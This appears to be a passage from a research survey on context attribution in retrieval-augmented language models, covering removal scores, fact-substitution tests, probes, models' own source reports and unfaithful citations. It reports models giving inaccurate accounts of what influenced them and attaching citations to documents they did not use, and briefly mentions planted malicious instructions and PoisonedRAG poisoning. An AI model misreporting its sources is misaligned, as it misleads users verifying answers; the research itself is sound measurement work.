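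AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out scoring, which otherwise needs a separate run of the model for each source. It reuses the computation for the part of the context before the removed source. It can also score whole paragraphs first and then score sentences only in the most important ones, or use a small model from the same family in place of the large one. Together these methods can make scoring more than 300 times faster, but the results only approximate the true scores.

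TracLLM is designed for very long contexts. It divides the context into groups, scores each group, discards the low-scoring ones, and splits the rest, then repeats this until single texts remain. It can combine several kinds of score, including how likely the response is when a text is the only context, by taking the highest. Unlike TracLLM, *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) needs access to the model's internals. For each word of the answer, it finds the words in the context whose internal representations are most similar to that word's and divides the credit among them with Shapley values.

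These methods work well when the context is the only possible source of a response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into documents, and ContextCite gave the instruction the highest score in more than 95% of cases. TracLLM found 89% of the false texts that the PoisonedRAG attack had planted among documents for Natural Questions. The model would not have produced the attacker's response from memory, so removing the planted text had a large effect.

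### When memory and the documents agree

The *Jaws* question is harder. Suppose that this time the retrieved page does give Spielberg's birthplace, and the model answers "Cincinnati" with a probability of 0.98 when it has the page and 0.97 when it doesn't. The leave-one-out score is log(0.98/0.97), or about 0.01, so a page that fully supports the answer gets nearly the same score as an irrelevant one.

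A Shapley value helped with the handbook and the memo, but it doesn't help here. The page is the only document, so there is only one order in which to add documents, and the page's Shapley value is 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. Every comparison starts from 0.97 because a tester can't remove what the model remembers the way they can remove a memo that repeats the handbook.

The small score doesn't show that the model used its memory, either. The 0.97 comes from a run without the page, but the model had the page when it produced the answer and may have copied the city from it. When either source would be enough, removing the page doesn't show which one the model used.

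Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite can give a low score to a source that supports a statement if the model already knows the fact. They call this unintuitive, but it is not a mistake under their definition, since the source made no difference. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, count it as a failure, because a system that relies on the scores might discard the passage a user needs to check the answer. Their example is a page of software documentation that correctly describes a command the model already knows. Both positions are reasonable, but they differ on what the scores are for. Someone choosing which page to cite should test whether each page supports the answer, which doesn't require a causal score.

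Removal can also give a page too much credit. Suppose the original *Jaws* page raises the probability of "Cincinnati" from 0.60 to 0.95 by reminding the model who the director was. The page scores 0.46, although it doesn't mention the city. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether the highest-scoring sentences support the statement. When Llama-3-8B judged its own answers this way, it separated right from wrong ones substantially better than when it reread the whole context. The check would flag "Cincinnati" as unsupported.

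### Four methods on material of known origin

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on text that they knew the models had or hadn't been trained on. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, they collected three passages from text they would use for training and three from text they would hold out. GPT-4o then combined the six passages into one readable document, with each passage's origin still marked.

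The researchers trained three open models, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on the first body of text. Accuracy without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the training had put much of the material into the weights.

Attribution methods produce scores, not source labels, so the researchers added rules to convert the scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, the rule labeled a passage "context" if it had more than an equal share of the total positive score (one sixth, with six passages) and "weights" otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also considered how well the model could produce the response with no context. The researchers then checked the labels on questions that a model could not answer without context until after the training.

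Since half the passages came from each source, random labels would be right 50% of the time. The best result was 52%, from TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B. Changing the cut-off between the labels didn't help, because the scores carried almost no information about a passage's origin.

This is good evidence that a passage's score can't be used to tell whether the model already knew its contents, but weaker evidence about which source produced an answer. The labels are based on whether a passage appeared in the training text, and a passage can appear there without having helped the model answer the question. Under the AttriBoT rule, a held-back passage that is useless also gets a low score and is wrongly labeled "weights". So even a perfect measure of what caused each answer could have scored close to chance.

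The change in rankings is more direct evidence that memory affects the scores. Trinh and colleagues ranked the same six passages by score for the same question before and after training. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They consider this a fault, since a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. But a contributive score ought to change when a passage stops making a difference. They report no comparison with models trained on unrelated text, so some of the change may come from training in general.

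Even before training, one passage could often substitute for another. When Qwen3-32B received only the highest-scoring passage, it kept 56% to 86% of the accuracy gain from the full context, depending on the method. It lost only 5% to 25% of that gain when it received everything except that passage.

Removing the documents across many questions can show how much a system depends on them. If removal changes 30% of the answers beyond the usual variation between runs, those answers depended on having documents. The other 70% may have come from the documents or from the model's memory. For a single answer, a large effect shows that the document mattered, but a small effect doesn't show which source the answer came from.

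### Replacing a fact with a false one

When a model's memory and a document agree on an answer, putting a false fact in the document can show which of the two the model is using. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard form of this test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In one example, the question is who the United States fought in the First World War, and the document says that it declared war on Germany. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" throughout the document and asked again. A model that uses the document should now answer "Taiwan", but the model they tested still answered "Germany".

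To do this at scale, a program picked out questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another item of the same type. Longpre and colleagues counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then measured how often it kept the original answer (pₒ) and how often it gave the substitute (pₛ), and defined the *memorisation ratio* as

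pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ).

If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% of the time and something else otherwise, its ratio is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29.

The models were versions of Google's T5, fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage. One trained on Natural Questions kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news articles up to 75%. Larger models kept it more often. Later researchers extended the test to systems that read several passages, and *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models relied more on memory when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants.

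For a single answer, replacing the evidence is more informative than removing it. Suppose we change the city on the birthplace page from Cincinnati to Cleveland. If the model answers "Cleveland", it must have taken the city from the page, so the page can determine the answer even though removing it had no visible effect. If the model still answers "Cincinnati", it answered from memory this time. That doesn't prove it ignored the original page, because a model might copy a page that agrees with its memory but reject one that conflicts with it.

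When the context is insufficient, a tester can still replace a fact that it does contain. The original *Jaws* page names the director but not his birthplace, so the tester can change the director. If the page named Martin Scorsese and the model answered "New York", the model would have taken the director from the page and the birthplace from memory. If it still answered "Cincinnati", the page probably contributed little to either step.

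A model's answers in such a test depend heavily on how the question is worded. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. Rephrasing the question changed how often a model gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points (80 in the abstract). The largest change was in Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of".

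Inserting 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells between the false statement and the question also made Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, follow the false statement 93% of the time instead of 29%. In some Qwen and Ministral models, the same kind of text had the opposite effect. The researchers conclude that the balance between memory and context is "not a stable, model-level property". An operator would therefore have to run substitutions with the prompt, document lengths and model that the system uses.

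This test also needs a closed-book comparison. When the prompt named a false author for a book, small models almost never answered from memory, which looks like faithful reading. But several of them couldn't name any of the authors without the false statement, so they had no remembered answer to give instead.

### Questions that memory cannot answer

Testers can avoid overlap between the model's memory and the retrieved documents by writing questions about things that don't exist. Liu, Zhang and colleagues' method, SeedRG, does this by rewriting existing benchmark questions. A language model extracts the chain of facts needed for the answer and replaces each name in the question, answer and documents with an invented one of the same type. For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about the singer of a band called Mellow Vibes Harmony.

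SeedRG then checks that the chain of facts still has the same structure and asks the new question three times without documents. If any reply contains the right answer, it discards the question and tries other names.

The table gives the accuracy of three models on 74 questions from HotpotQA and on their rewritten versions.

| Model | Original, no documents | Rewritten, no documents | Original, right documents | Rewritten, right documents |
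|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% | 13.5% | 93.2% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 4.1% | 81.1% | 51.4% |

The first two columns of figures show that the rewriting removed most of the help from memory. The models still answered 14–17% of the rewritten QASC questions correctly, but random guessing would score 12.5% because each question has eight options. Telling a model to write new questions that need the documents worked much less well. Its questions were often about real things, such as the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, and the models answered 18–53% of them correctly without documents.

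Rewriting questions so that memory doesn't help the model also reveals differences between retrieval systems. On the original HotpotQA questions, GPT-5 scored 86.5% with documents from HippoRAG and 85.1% with documents from OGRAG. On the rewritten questions, it scored 47.3% with HippoRAG and 29.7% with OGRAG.

The last two columns are harder to interpret. Even with the right documents, GPT-5 lost about 40 points when the names changed. Perhaps much of its accuracy had come from memory. But GPT-4o-mini, the small model that did the rewriting, may also have produced confusing or faulty questions.

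Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) controlled the rewriting much more carefully in *MemoReason*. They wrote 12 questions on each of 100 Wikipedia introductions and made ten fictitious versions of each document, with rules that kept dates in order and totals adding up. Fifteen people checked the material and found that nearly half of the question-and-answer pairs drafted by Claude Opus 4.6 needed changes, which is a reason to suspect errors in a pipeline with only automatic checks. Nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, but by at most about 16 points, so faulty rewriting probably explains part of GPT-5's 40-point drop.

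When the models failed on the fictitious versions, they rarely gave the corresponding real-world fact. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to reason about, even when the model doesn't recall the answer. Counting every point lost on the fictitious versions as recall would therefore overstate how often models answer from memory.

Tighidet and colleagues also included questions that the document doesn't answer, where the right response is to decline. If models answer such questions from memory, they should decline more reliably when the names are invented, because they have no knowledge of those names to recall. On reasoning questions of this kind, invented names improved OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's results by 4.2 points and GPT-OSS-20B's by an insignificant 0.8, but worsened OLMo-3-7B-Think's by 5.5. Only OLMo-3-7B-Instruct shows the expected sign of memory fallback, and the effect is small.

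Invented questions give the cleanest measure of how well a system as a whole finds and reads documents, because a right answer must have come from the documents or from a guess. But they can't show where the system got "Cincinnati", since they exclude everything the model knows. The answer to the employee's question about leave is also outside the model's knowledge, so removing the handbook page is an informative test even for a single answer.

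## Finding the source inside the model or by asking it

Removing a page can't show where an answer came from if the model gives the same answer without it. Researchers have therefore looked at what happens inside the model while it answers, and have also asked it where the answer came from.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. After each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts some property of the text or the answer. The most basic kind computes

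p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ again squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To build one, a researcher collects answers whose source they know and fits w and b so that p is close to 1 for answers from memory and close to 0 for answers from the context.

If the probe then sorts new answers correctly, the hidden states differ between the two groups, but the difference may not reflect the source. If all the recalled answers were about capital cities and all the copied ones about footballers, a probe could succeed by detecting the topic. A probe's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how the researcher obtained the answers whose source is known.

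Reading an answer from the context and recalling it from memory may be different processes inside the model. *Context Copying Modulation*, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) and similar studies treat them as separate. *Three Regimes* summarises experiments that tie reading to attention heads, which copy information from earlier text, and recall to feed-forward layers, which add stored knowledge. Both can work at the same time. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) therefore studies how memory and context jointly shape a model's explanations, whereas earlier work placed them at opposite ends of one scale.

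### Forcing a model to recall or to read

Researchers usually get answers whose source is known by making the context contradict the model's memory, as in the substitution tests. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) labels each answer by whether it matches the context or the memory, and treats any other answer as having no defined source. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that a probe trained this way may learn how a model resolves a contradiction rather than where an answer comes from when there is no contradiction.

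Their alternative, AttriWiki, gives the model only one possible source for each answer. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages, used a program to pick out the names in each passage, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, keep up to three per passage. They then tested whether the model under study could produce each name without the full passage, prompting it with an invented dialogue, a direct question, and the passage's text up to the name. For a passage about the Battle of Evesham, the model had to name Henry III as the king of England at the time. The model counted as knowing a name if it succeeded on at least one of the three prompts.

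If the model knew the name, GPT-4o-mini removed every mention of it from the passage and added an unfinished sentence of the form "The [description] is called". The model could complete this sentence only from memory. If the model didn't know the name, GPT-4o-mini left it in the passage and removed a different name, so that a missing name wouldn't reveal which group an example belonged to. In that case, the model could complete the sentence only by reading the passage. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 labelled examples for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with no human labelling.

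Brink and colleagues scored their probes by macro-F1, which averages the scores for the two groups so that a probe can't do well by favouring the larger one. A perfect score is 1. Probes that used only the last layer scored 0.84–0.90. Probes that combined all the layers with learned weights reached 0.96 using the hidden state at the last token of the name, and 0.91–0.93 at the first token of the reply, before the model had written the name. The most useful layers were in the middle of the stack or slightly above it.

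A classifier given only the text of the passages scored 0.65–0.67, clearly better than guessing. The two groups differ in more than their source, because names a model has learned about tend to appear in different kinds of passages from names it hasn't. Some of the 0.96 score may therefore reflect how famous a fact is.

The probes also did well on questions from outside Wikipedia, with 92% to over 99% accuracy. The WebQuestions set came with no passages, so the answers had to come from memory. The SQuAD set came with passages containing the answers, and the researchers kept only the questions that the model had failed without them. A classifier that only detected whether there was a passage would have scored 100% on both sets, so Brink and colleagues also paired questions that the model could answer from memory with random passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory,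 so it wasn't simply detecting a passage.

The AttriWiki probe did much worse when the random passage contained the answer's exact words. Its accuracy on Llama fell to 72.4%, and a more complex probe fell to 54.1%, close to guessing. This is a serious weakness for retrieval, since searches often return pages that mention the right name in the wrong context. On prompts that contradicted the model's memory, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.77–0.81, better than an earlier probe trained on such contradictions (0.64–0.76) but well below 0.96. On facts about companies and their products, it scored only 0.37 for Mistral and 0.54 for Llama.

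### When both sources are available

None of AttriWiki's training examples gave the model a choice of source, so they can't show whether the probe works when memory and the passage agree. Brink and colleagues tested this case once, by giving the model SQuAD passages with questions it could already answer without them. The probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage.

They conclude that models overwhelmingly use the context when either the context or memory could supply the answer. The probe can't be detecting only whether the model knows the fact, since the model knew all of the facts in this test. But they had no independent record of which source the model used, so they couldn't check the 87.1%. In AttriWiki, the passage contained the answer in every reading example and in none of the recall examples. A probe that had learned to detect whether the passage supplies a fitting answer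 would score highly on that data. It would also label most answers "context" when both sources were available, whichever one the model had used.

This limits what the probe adds in practice. When the *Jaws* page doesn't give Spielberg's birthplace, comparing the answer with the page is enough to show that "Cincinnati" can't have been copied from it. The probe would be most useful when the page does give the birthplace, but its accuracy in that case is unknown.

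Brink and colleagues also compared the probe's labels with whether the answers were right. When the model had the fact in memory and the passage was irrelevant, answers that the probe attributed to the passage were wrong up to about 70% more often than those it attributed to memory. This is a relative increase, so an error rate of 20% would become 34%. When the model lacked the fact and the passage supplied it, answers that the probe attributed to memory were wrong about 30% more often than those it attributed to the passage.

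The smaller figure casts doubt on the labels. The model had already failed these questions without the passage, so nearly every answer that really came from memory should be wrong. If all of them were, a 30% increase would mean that the answers attributed to the passage were wrong 1/1.3, or 77%, of the time. That is implausibly high for a model reading a passage that contains the answer, so many of the answers that the probe attributed to memory probably came from the passage.

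A working probe would need little extra computation, because it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway. Adding Qwen to the study cost $2.33 in fees for GPT-4o-mini and took up to ten hours on one graphics processor. But every model needs its own probe, and a new one after each update. If a model's weights aren't public, only its developer can build one.

### Comparing hidden states with and without the document

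*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the case where the document and the model's memory agree. Its method runs the model once with the document and once without it, and records the hidden state at the last token in each run. At each layer, it subtracts one state from the other and measures how far the difference extends along the direction in which the differences vary most across a sample of 100 passages. A logistic regression then combines these measurements, one per layer, from between 10 and 23 layers.

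Yu and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 250 short Wikipedia passages per model. Half came from before March 2017 and had probably been in the models' training data. The rest came from after February 2018, and they treated these as text the models hadn't seen. They used the regression to tell the two groups apart and measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen passage from the first group gets a higher score than one from the second, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, while standard tests for training data, which use only the probability the model assigns to the text, reached 0.55–0.60.

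These figures suggest that a model processes a passage differently if it has probably seen it before, but Yu and colleagues state that the method "does not certify which source an individual generation used". A model can take an answer from the page in front of it even if it trained on that page, and it can recall a fact when given an unfamiliar page because it learned the fact elsewhere. If Spielberg's page had been in the training data, a high score would show only that the model could have known his birthplace already.

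There is also reason to doubt that the method detects training data. On a different set of Wikipedia passages, its AUC was 0.48–0.55, about the same as guessing. The researchers attribute this to training and non-training passages coming from different kinds of sources, but they describe their book data as split by domain too, and the method's AUC on that data was 0.84–0.97.

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a reworked study under the same main title and tested the method on models whose training order is public. For five Pythia models, they knew exactly which passages the model had seen by a given point in its training and which came later. The AUC was 0.505–0.510 for these models and 0.508 for OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose training data is also known. The OLMo test was too small to rule out a weak signal, with an 80% chance of detecting an AUC of 0.57, but it should easily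 have detected one of 0.71. The models differ from the original nine, so the comparison isn't exact, but the most likely explanation is that the earlier scores largely reflected differences between older and newer Wikipedia articles. The researchers now treat the nine-model result only as a preliminary screen.

The October study had more success when the document contradicted the model's memory. Llama-3.1-8B answered 120 questions with passages that gave a false answer. It followed the passage on 75, kept its own answer on 37, and did neither on 8. Yu and colleagues compared the hidden states on the false passage with those on a passage that agreed with the model. The size of the difference predicted which answer the model would give with an AUC of 0.96, versus 0.87 for ContextCite's removal scores. They could also change the model's answer by adding a fixed direction to the hidden states.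 In OLMo, this reversed 215 of the 500 answers that had initially come from memory, and the model still gave the right answer on 97.4% of the passages that agreed with it.

So hidden states can show which source a model will follow when two sources disagree. But Yu and colleagues point out that a model that answers "Rome" after someone changes "Paris" to "Rome" on a page may still have recalled "Paris" from memory when the original page also said "Paris".

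### What a source report depends on

Operators without access to hidden states can ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev and colleagues studied how models produce this reply, which they call a *source report*. The model might look back at the document to see whether it contains the answer, check whether the answer fits what it already knows, or use some trace left over from producing the answer.

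The method relies on the *cache*. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for every token at every layer and uses them when processing later tokens. The numbers for a token depend on everything before it, so the question "What is the capital of France?" produces different numbers when it follows a different document. A researcher can therefore keep the words of a conversation the same and replace only the cached numbers.

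The researchers started with 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors, and wrote seven one-sentence documents for each. They told the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted the models' own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. The table shows the four kinds of document for the question about France's capital, with the answers and reports the researchers expected.

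| Kind of document | What it states | Expected report | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Names Paris as France's capital | "context" | Paris |
| False | Names Tokyo as France's capital | "context" | Tokyo |
| Irrelevant | Names the capital of a different country, Canada | "knowledge" | Paris |
| Neutral | Describes melting snow and mentions no capital | "knowledge" | Paris |

In each run, the model read the document and the question, and then answered. The researchers then edited the cache and asked the model for the source of its answer, and it replied "context" or "knowledge". They tested two sizes of OLMo 3 and two of Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

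In one experiment, the researchers edited only the document's part of the cache. After the models had answered "Tokyo" from the false document, the researchers deleted the document or replaced it with the irrelevant one. The models still reported "context" every time, although they could quote the replacement when asked. Adding a true document after the models had answered "Paris" from memory never changed their report from "knowledge" to "context". The models were therefore not rereading the document to produce their reports.

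In the next experiment, the researchers left the document unchanged and replaced the part of the cache that covered the question and answer. They paired runs with identical questions and answers but different documents, such as two runs that answered "Paris", one after the true document and one after the sentence about snow. All the documents for a fact had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy one run's numbers into the other position by position. In every eligible run, on all four models and in both directions, the model's report matched the run the numbers came from. Copying from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. Since the words were identical before and after copying, the models couldn't have been judging only by how well the answer fit their knowledge.

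The researchers repeated both experiments on Wikipedia paragraphs, with nearly the same results. Replacing the question-and-answer cache there changed 97.2–100% of reports.

To find the part of the cache that mattered, they also averaged the difference between runs with a true document and runs with an irrelevant one, then added or subtracted this average after the model had answered. At a fixed strength, this reversed 98.9–100% of reports on the two smaller models, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Making the same change while the model was answering often changed the answer too. With a false document, it moved 51–71% of answers from the document's value to the remembered one, and 73–85% in the other direction. This is the best evidence that the trace is related to which source a model uses.

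### Why this doesn't show that reports are accurate

A model's report of its source can depend on a trace and still be wrong. When the researchers copied in the cache from a run with the true document, a model that had seen only the sentence about snow reported "context" as its source. The experiment shows what controls the report, but it was designed to produce false reports.

The design also can't measure how accurately the model reports its source, because the researchers kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report. They did this so that each edit started from a known state. This filter removed up to 8% of runs in most conditions and 18–19% in one, mostly because the model refused to answer. It would also have removed any run in which the model misreported its source.

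The researchers assumed that a model given the true document would answer from it, so they expected it to report "context". But they had also chosen facts that the models could recall, so the model may have either copied "Paris" from the document or remembered it, and nobody knows which. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the trace may record that a useful document was available, that the model used it, or some mixture. If it records only availability, a model would report "context" whenever the document contains the answer, which a simple text search could also detect.

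One result fits that reading. On three of the four models, copying only the question's part of the cache changed 75–100% of reports, while copying only the answer's part changed 0–3%. Much of the trace therefore forms before the model has written anything. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the model also chooses the first word of its answer at the end of the question.

### Reports in ordinary use

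No one seems to have checked models' reports of their sources against independent knowledge of the source when the models answer with ordinary retrieved pages. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Did the Model Use That?*. They gave models a question with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion, and asked them to end the reply with a line naming anything they had relied on. Then they asked the question four more times without the information.

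They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in four tries without it. They counted it as not influential if the model didn't give that answer, or gave it at least three times out of four without the information. They left the remaining cases unscored. Their measure is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential pieces credited + share of other pieces not credited),

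which is 0.5 for a model that always credits the information, never does, or chooses at random.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them credited only 1–31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others, for a score of ½ × (0.55 + 0.77) = 0.66. GPT-5 mini credited 71% and 65%, so its credits gave almost no information about whether a suggestion had mattered.

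Models may be less inclined to admit giving in to a user's suggestion than to admit relying on a retrieved page. Zhou and colleagues also used passages written to argue for wrong answers to science questions, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.66. It usually erred in the opposite direction, crediting the passage when the passage had made no difference. A model that made this error on the *Jaws* question would credit the page for a birthplace it would have given anyway.

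Zhou and colleagues trained models on their own replies, with only the last line rewritten to match the result of the removal test. This raised the scores of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on user suggestions from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When the answer agreed with the suggestion, so that a reader couldn't tell from the answer whether the suggestion had mattered, three of the trained models scored 0.69–0.82. Qwen3-8B's score on the science passages rose to 0.77–0.84. When a model was instead trained to mention the influence in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74, but the score for the line users see stayed at 0.50.

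Zhou and colleagues' standard also has difficulty when the page and the model's memory contain the same answer. If the page gives Spielberg's birthplace and the model would have said "Cincinnati" without it, the model should report "none", even if it copied the city from the page. They say that "non-influential" doesn't mean the model made no internal use of the information. Under Afendulev and colleagues' scheme, the model should report "context" in the same case, so no model could satisfy both. Neither scheme establishes whether the model actually used the page. Zhou and colleagues' standard is more useful for a user who wants to know whether the page added any evidence, but they warn that a reader may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge.

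Other studies of what models can report about themselves have mixed results. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, which tested Gemma 3 and Llama models, found near-perfect attribution in single trials. After a delay, attribution was no longer near-perfect and was better for externally supplied items, and corrective feedback made accuracy and confidence diverge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave equally good predictions, and other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own did. These predictions aren't source reports, but they suggest that a source report could sound informed without being so. An assistant with documents usually answers from them, so "the document" is a good guess for any model.

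Asking a model to cite its sources can also change its answers. *OmniTrace* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles text, audio and video, to cite a source after every sentence, and its accuracy on video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3%. On documents, hiding the parts that a tracing method identified did 1.7 times as much damage as hiding the same number of parts that the model cited. Asking for the source after the answer, as Afendulev and colleagues did, prevents the request from changing the answer.

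### A test with a known source

To settle whether probes or the model's own reports identify the source, researchers would need cases where both the page and the model's memory hold the answer, and an independent way to know which one the model used. Yu and colleagues say their May study lacked source labels enforced by experimental design.

One way to get cases where memory and the page agree would be to train a model on invented facts and then give it a page that states the same facts in different terms. The training text might say that a made-up firm gives five weeks of leave, and the page might say 25 days, which is the same amount for someone who works five days a week. The wording of the answer would hint at its source but wouldn't prove it, because a model could remember "five weeks" and convert it to match the page.

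The researchers could therefore also block one route at a time. To force recall, they would leave the page in the input but stop the model from using the line with the figure while it processes the question and writes the answer. To force reading, they would give the same page to a copy of the model that never saw the fact in training. The text would be identical in both groups, so a classifier given only the text would score 50%. A probe trained elsewhere, such as AttriWiki's, would have to label the answers correctly from the hidden states alone, and the model would have to report the source correctly when asked.

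Blocking a route changes the hidden states, so a probe might detect the blocking itself. To rule this out, the researchers would need to block an equally long, irrelevant line in other runs and confirm that the probe's labels didn't change. If the probe then labelled the forced-recall answers "context", it would be detecting what the page contains. If the model also reported "context" for those answers, its report would reflect what was available to it.

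Forced cases would still not cover every ordinary answer. When neither route is blocked, the model's memory and the page may both lead it to answer "Cincinnati". The correct label would then be "both", which neither AttriWiki's two classes nor Afendulev and colleagues' two-word report allows.

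## Citations to documents the answer did not come from

Most assistants don't describe the source of an answer in words. They put a citation, usually a number or a link, beside a statement, and readers naturally assume that the statement came from the cited page. In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues argued that evaluators should separate two properties of a citation. *Citation correctness* requires only that the cited document support the statement. *Citation faithfulness* requires three things:

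- the document is among those that the system retrieved,
- the document supports the statement, and
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Every faithful citation is therefore correct, but a correct citation can be unfaithful. The researchers were most concerned with *post-rationalisation*, where a model produces an answer from memory and then attaches a document that seems to agree.

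In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers "Berlin", citing two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, and the other says that Berlin has the best nightlife. The table shows three ways the model could have come to cite them.

| Cited document | What the model did | Correct | Faithful | What a reader finds there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that Berlin is the capital | Took the answer from the document | Yes | Yes | Support for the answer |
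| States that Berlin is the capital | Remembered the answer, then found a document that agrees | Yes | No | Support for the answer |
| Praises Berlin's night-life | Remembered the answer, then found a document containing the word | No | No | The word "Berlin" but no support |

A reader who opens the night-life page can see that the citation is bad. The reader can't tell the other two cases apart, because the answer and the citation are the same in both.

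Wallat and colleagues also describe a document that the model used but that doesn't contain the statement. The *Jaws* page would be an example if the assistant cited it for "Cincinnati". The page may have supplied the director, but it doesn't give his birthplace, so the citation is incorrect and therefore unfaithful. A reader can catch this error by opening the page.

### The experiment on Command R+

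Adding irrelevant text to the context shouldn't change a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages each. The model judged which passages were relevant, chose which to cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote it again with them.

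The researchers then took a phrase the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. A bare phrase states no fact, so they counted a citation to the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when that document was chosen at random. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else. The model repeated the original phrase in only 63–70% of its new answers. The 936 cases appear to be the ones, out of 1,344, in which it repeated the phrase.

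Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. That figure comes from one condition, in which they had pasted the model's own words into a document that already looked relevant, so it is not an estimate of how often citations are unfaithful when nobody has altered the documents. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so in some of these cases it may have kept the original citation and added another. The researchers tested only this model and acknowledge that their evidence is limited.

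A changed citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have read about the emperor penguin in the right passage and then chosen its citation by matching words. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ often picks citations superficially, but much weaker evidence about the source of its answers.

### Newer tests

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still in its context.

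They also ran a control that the original experiment lacked, using the same context without the added phrase. For relevant but uncited passages, the model never cited the passage in the control, but with the phrase it did so for 14.0% of statements on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a set of web text. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. By a loose count, the model cited the altered passage in 79–90% of these cases. Without the phrase it cited the passage in 100% of them, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, so some of the citations in their 55% might have occurred without the phrase too.

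On Natural Questions, Qwen cited altered random passages 10.8% of the time, close to Command R+'s 12%. The gap was much larger for relevant passages, at 14.0% for Qwen and 57% for Command R+. Khan and Bhuyan counted every statement, including those where the model didn't repeat the phrase. Excluding those statements would raise Qwen's 14.0% to roughly 19–23%, so the way statements were counted explains only part of the gap. The models also differ, and the one-citation rule forced Qwen to choose between the original passage and the altered one.

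Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewards right answers. Two of them cited altered passages about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. Their tests could have detected a change of about seven points. Khan and Bhuyan suggest that citations didn't improve because the training never rewarded good citations. They also concede that citing an altered passage could count as obeying the instruction to use the passages, since the words do appear there. They haven't checked by hand how often that interpretation fits.

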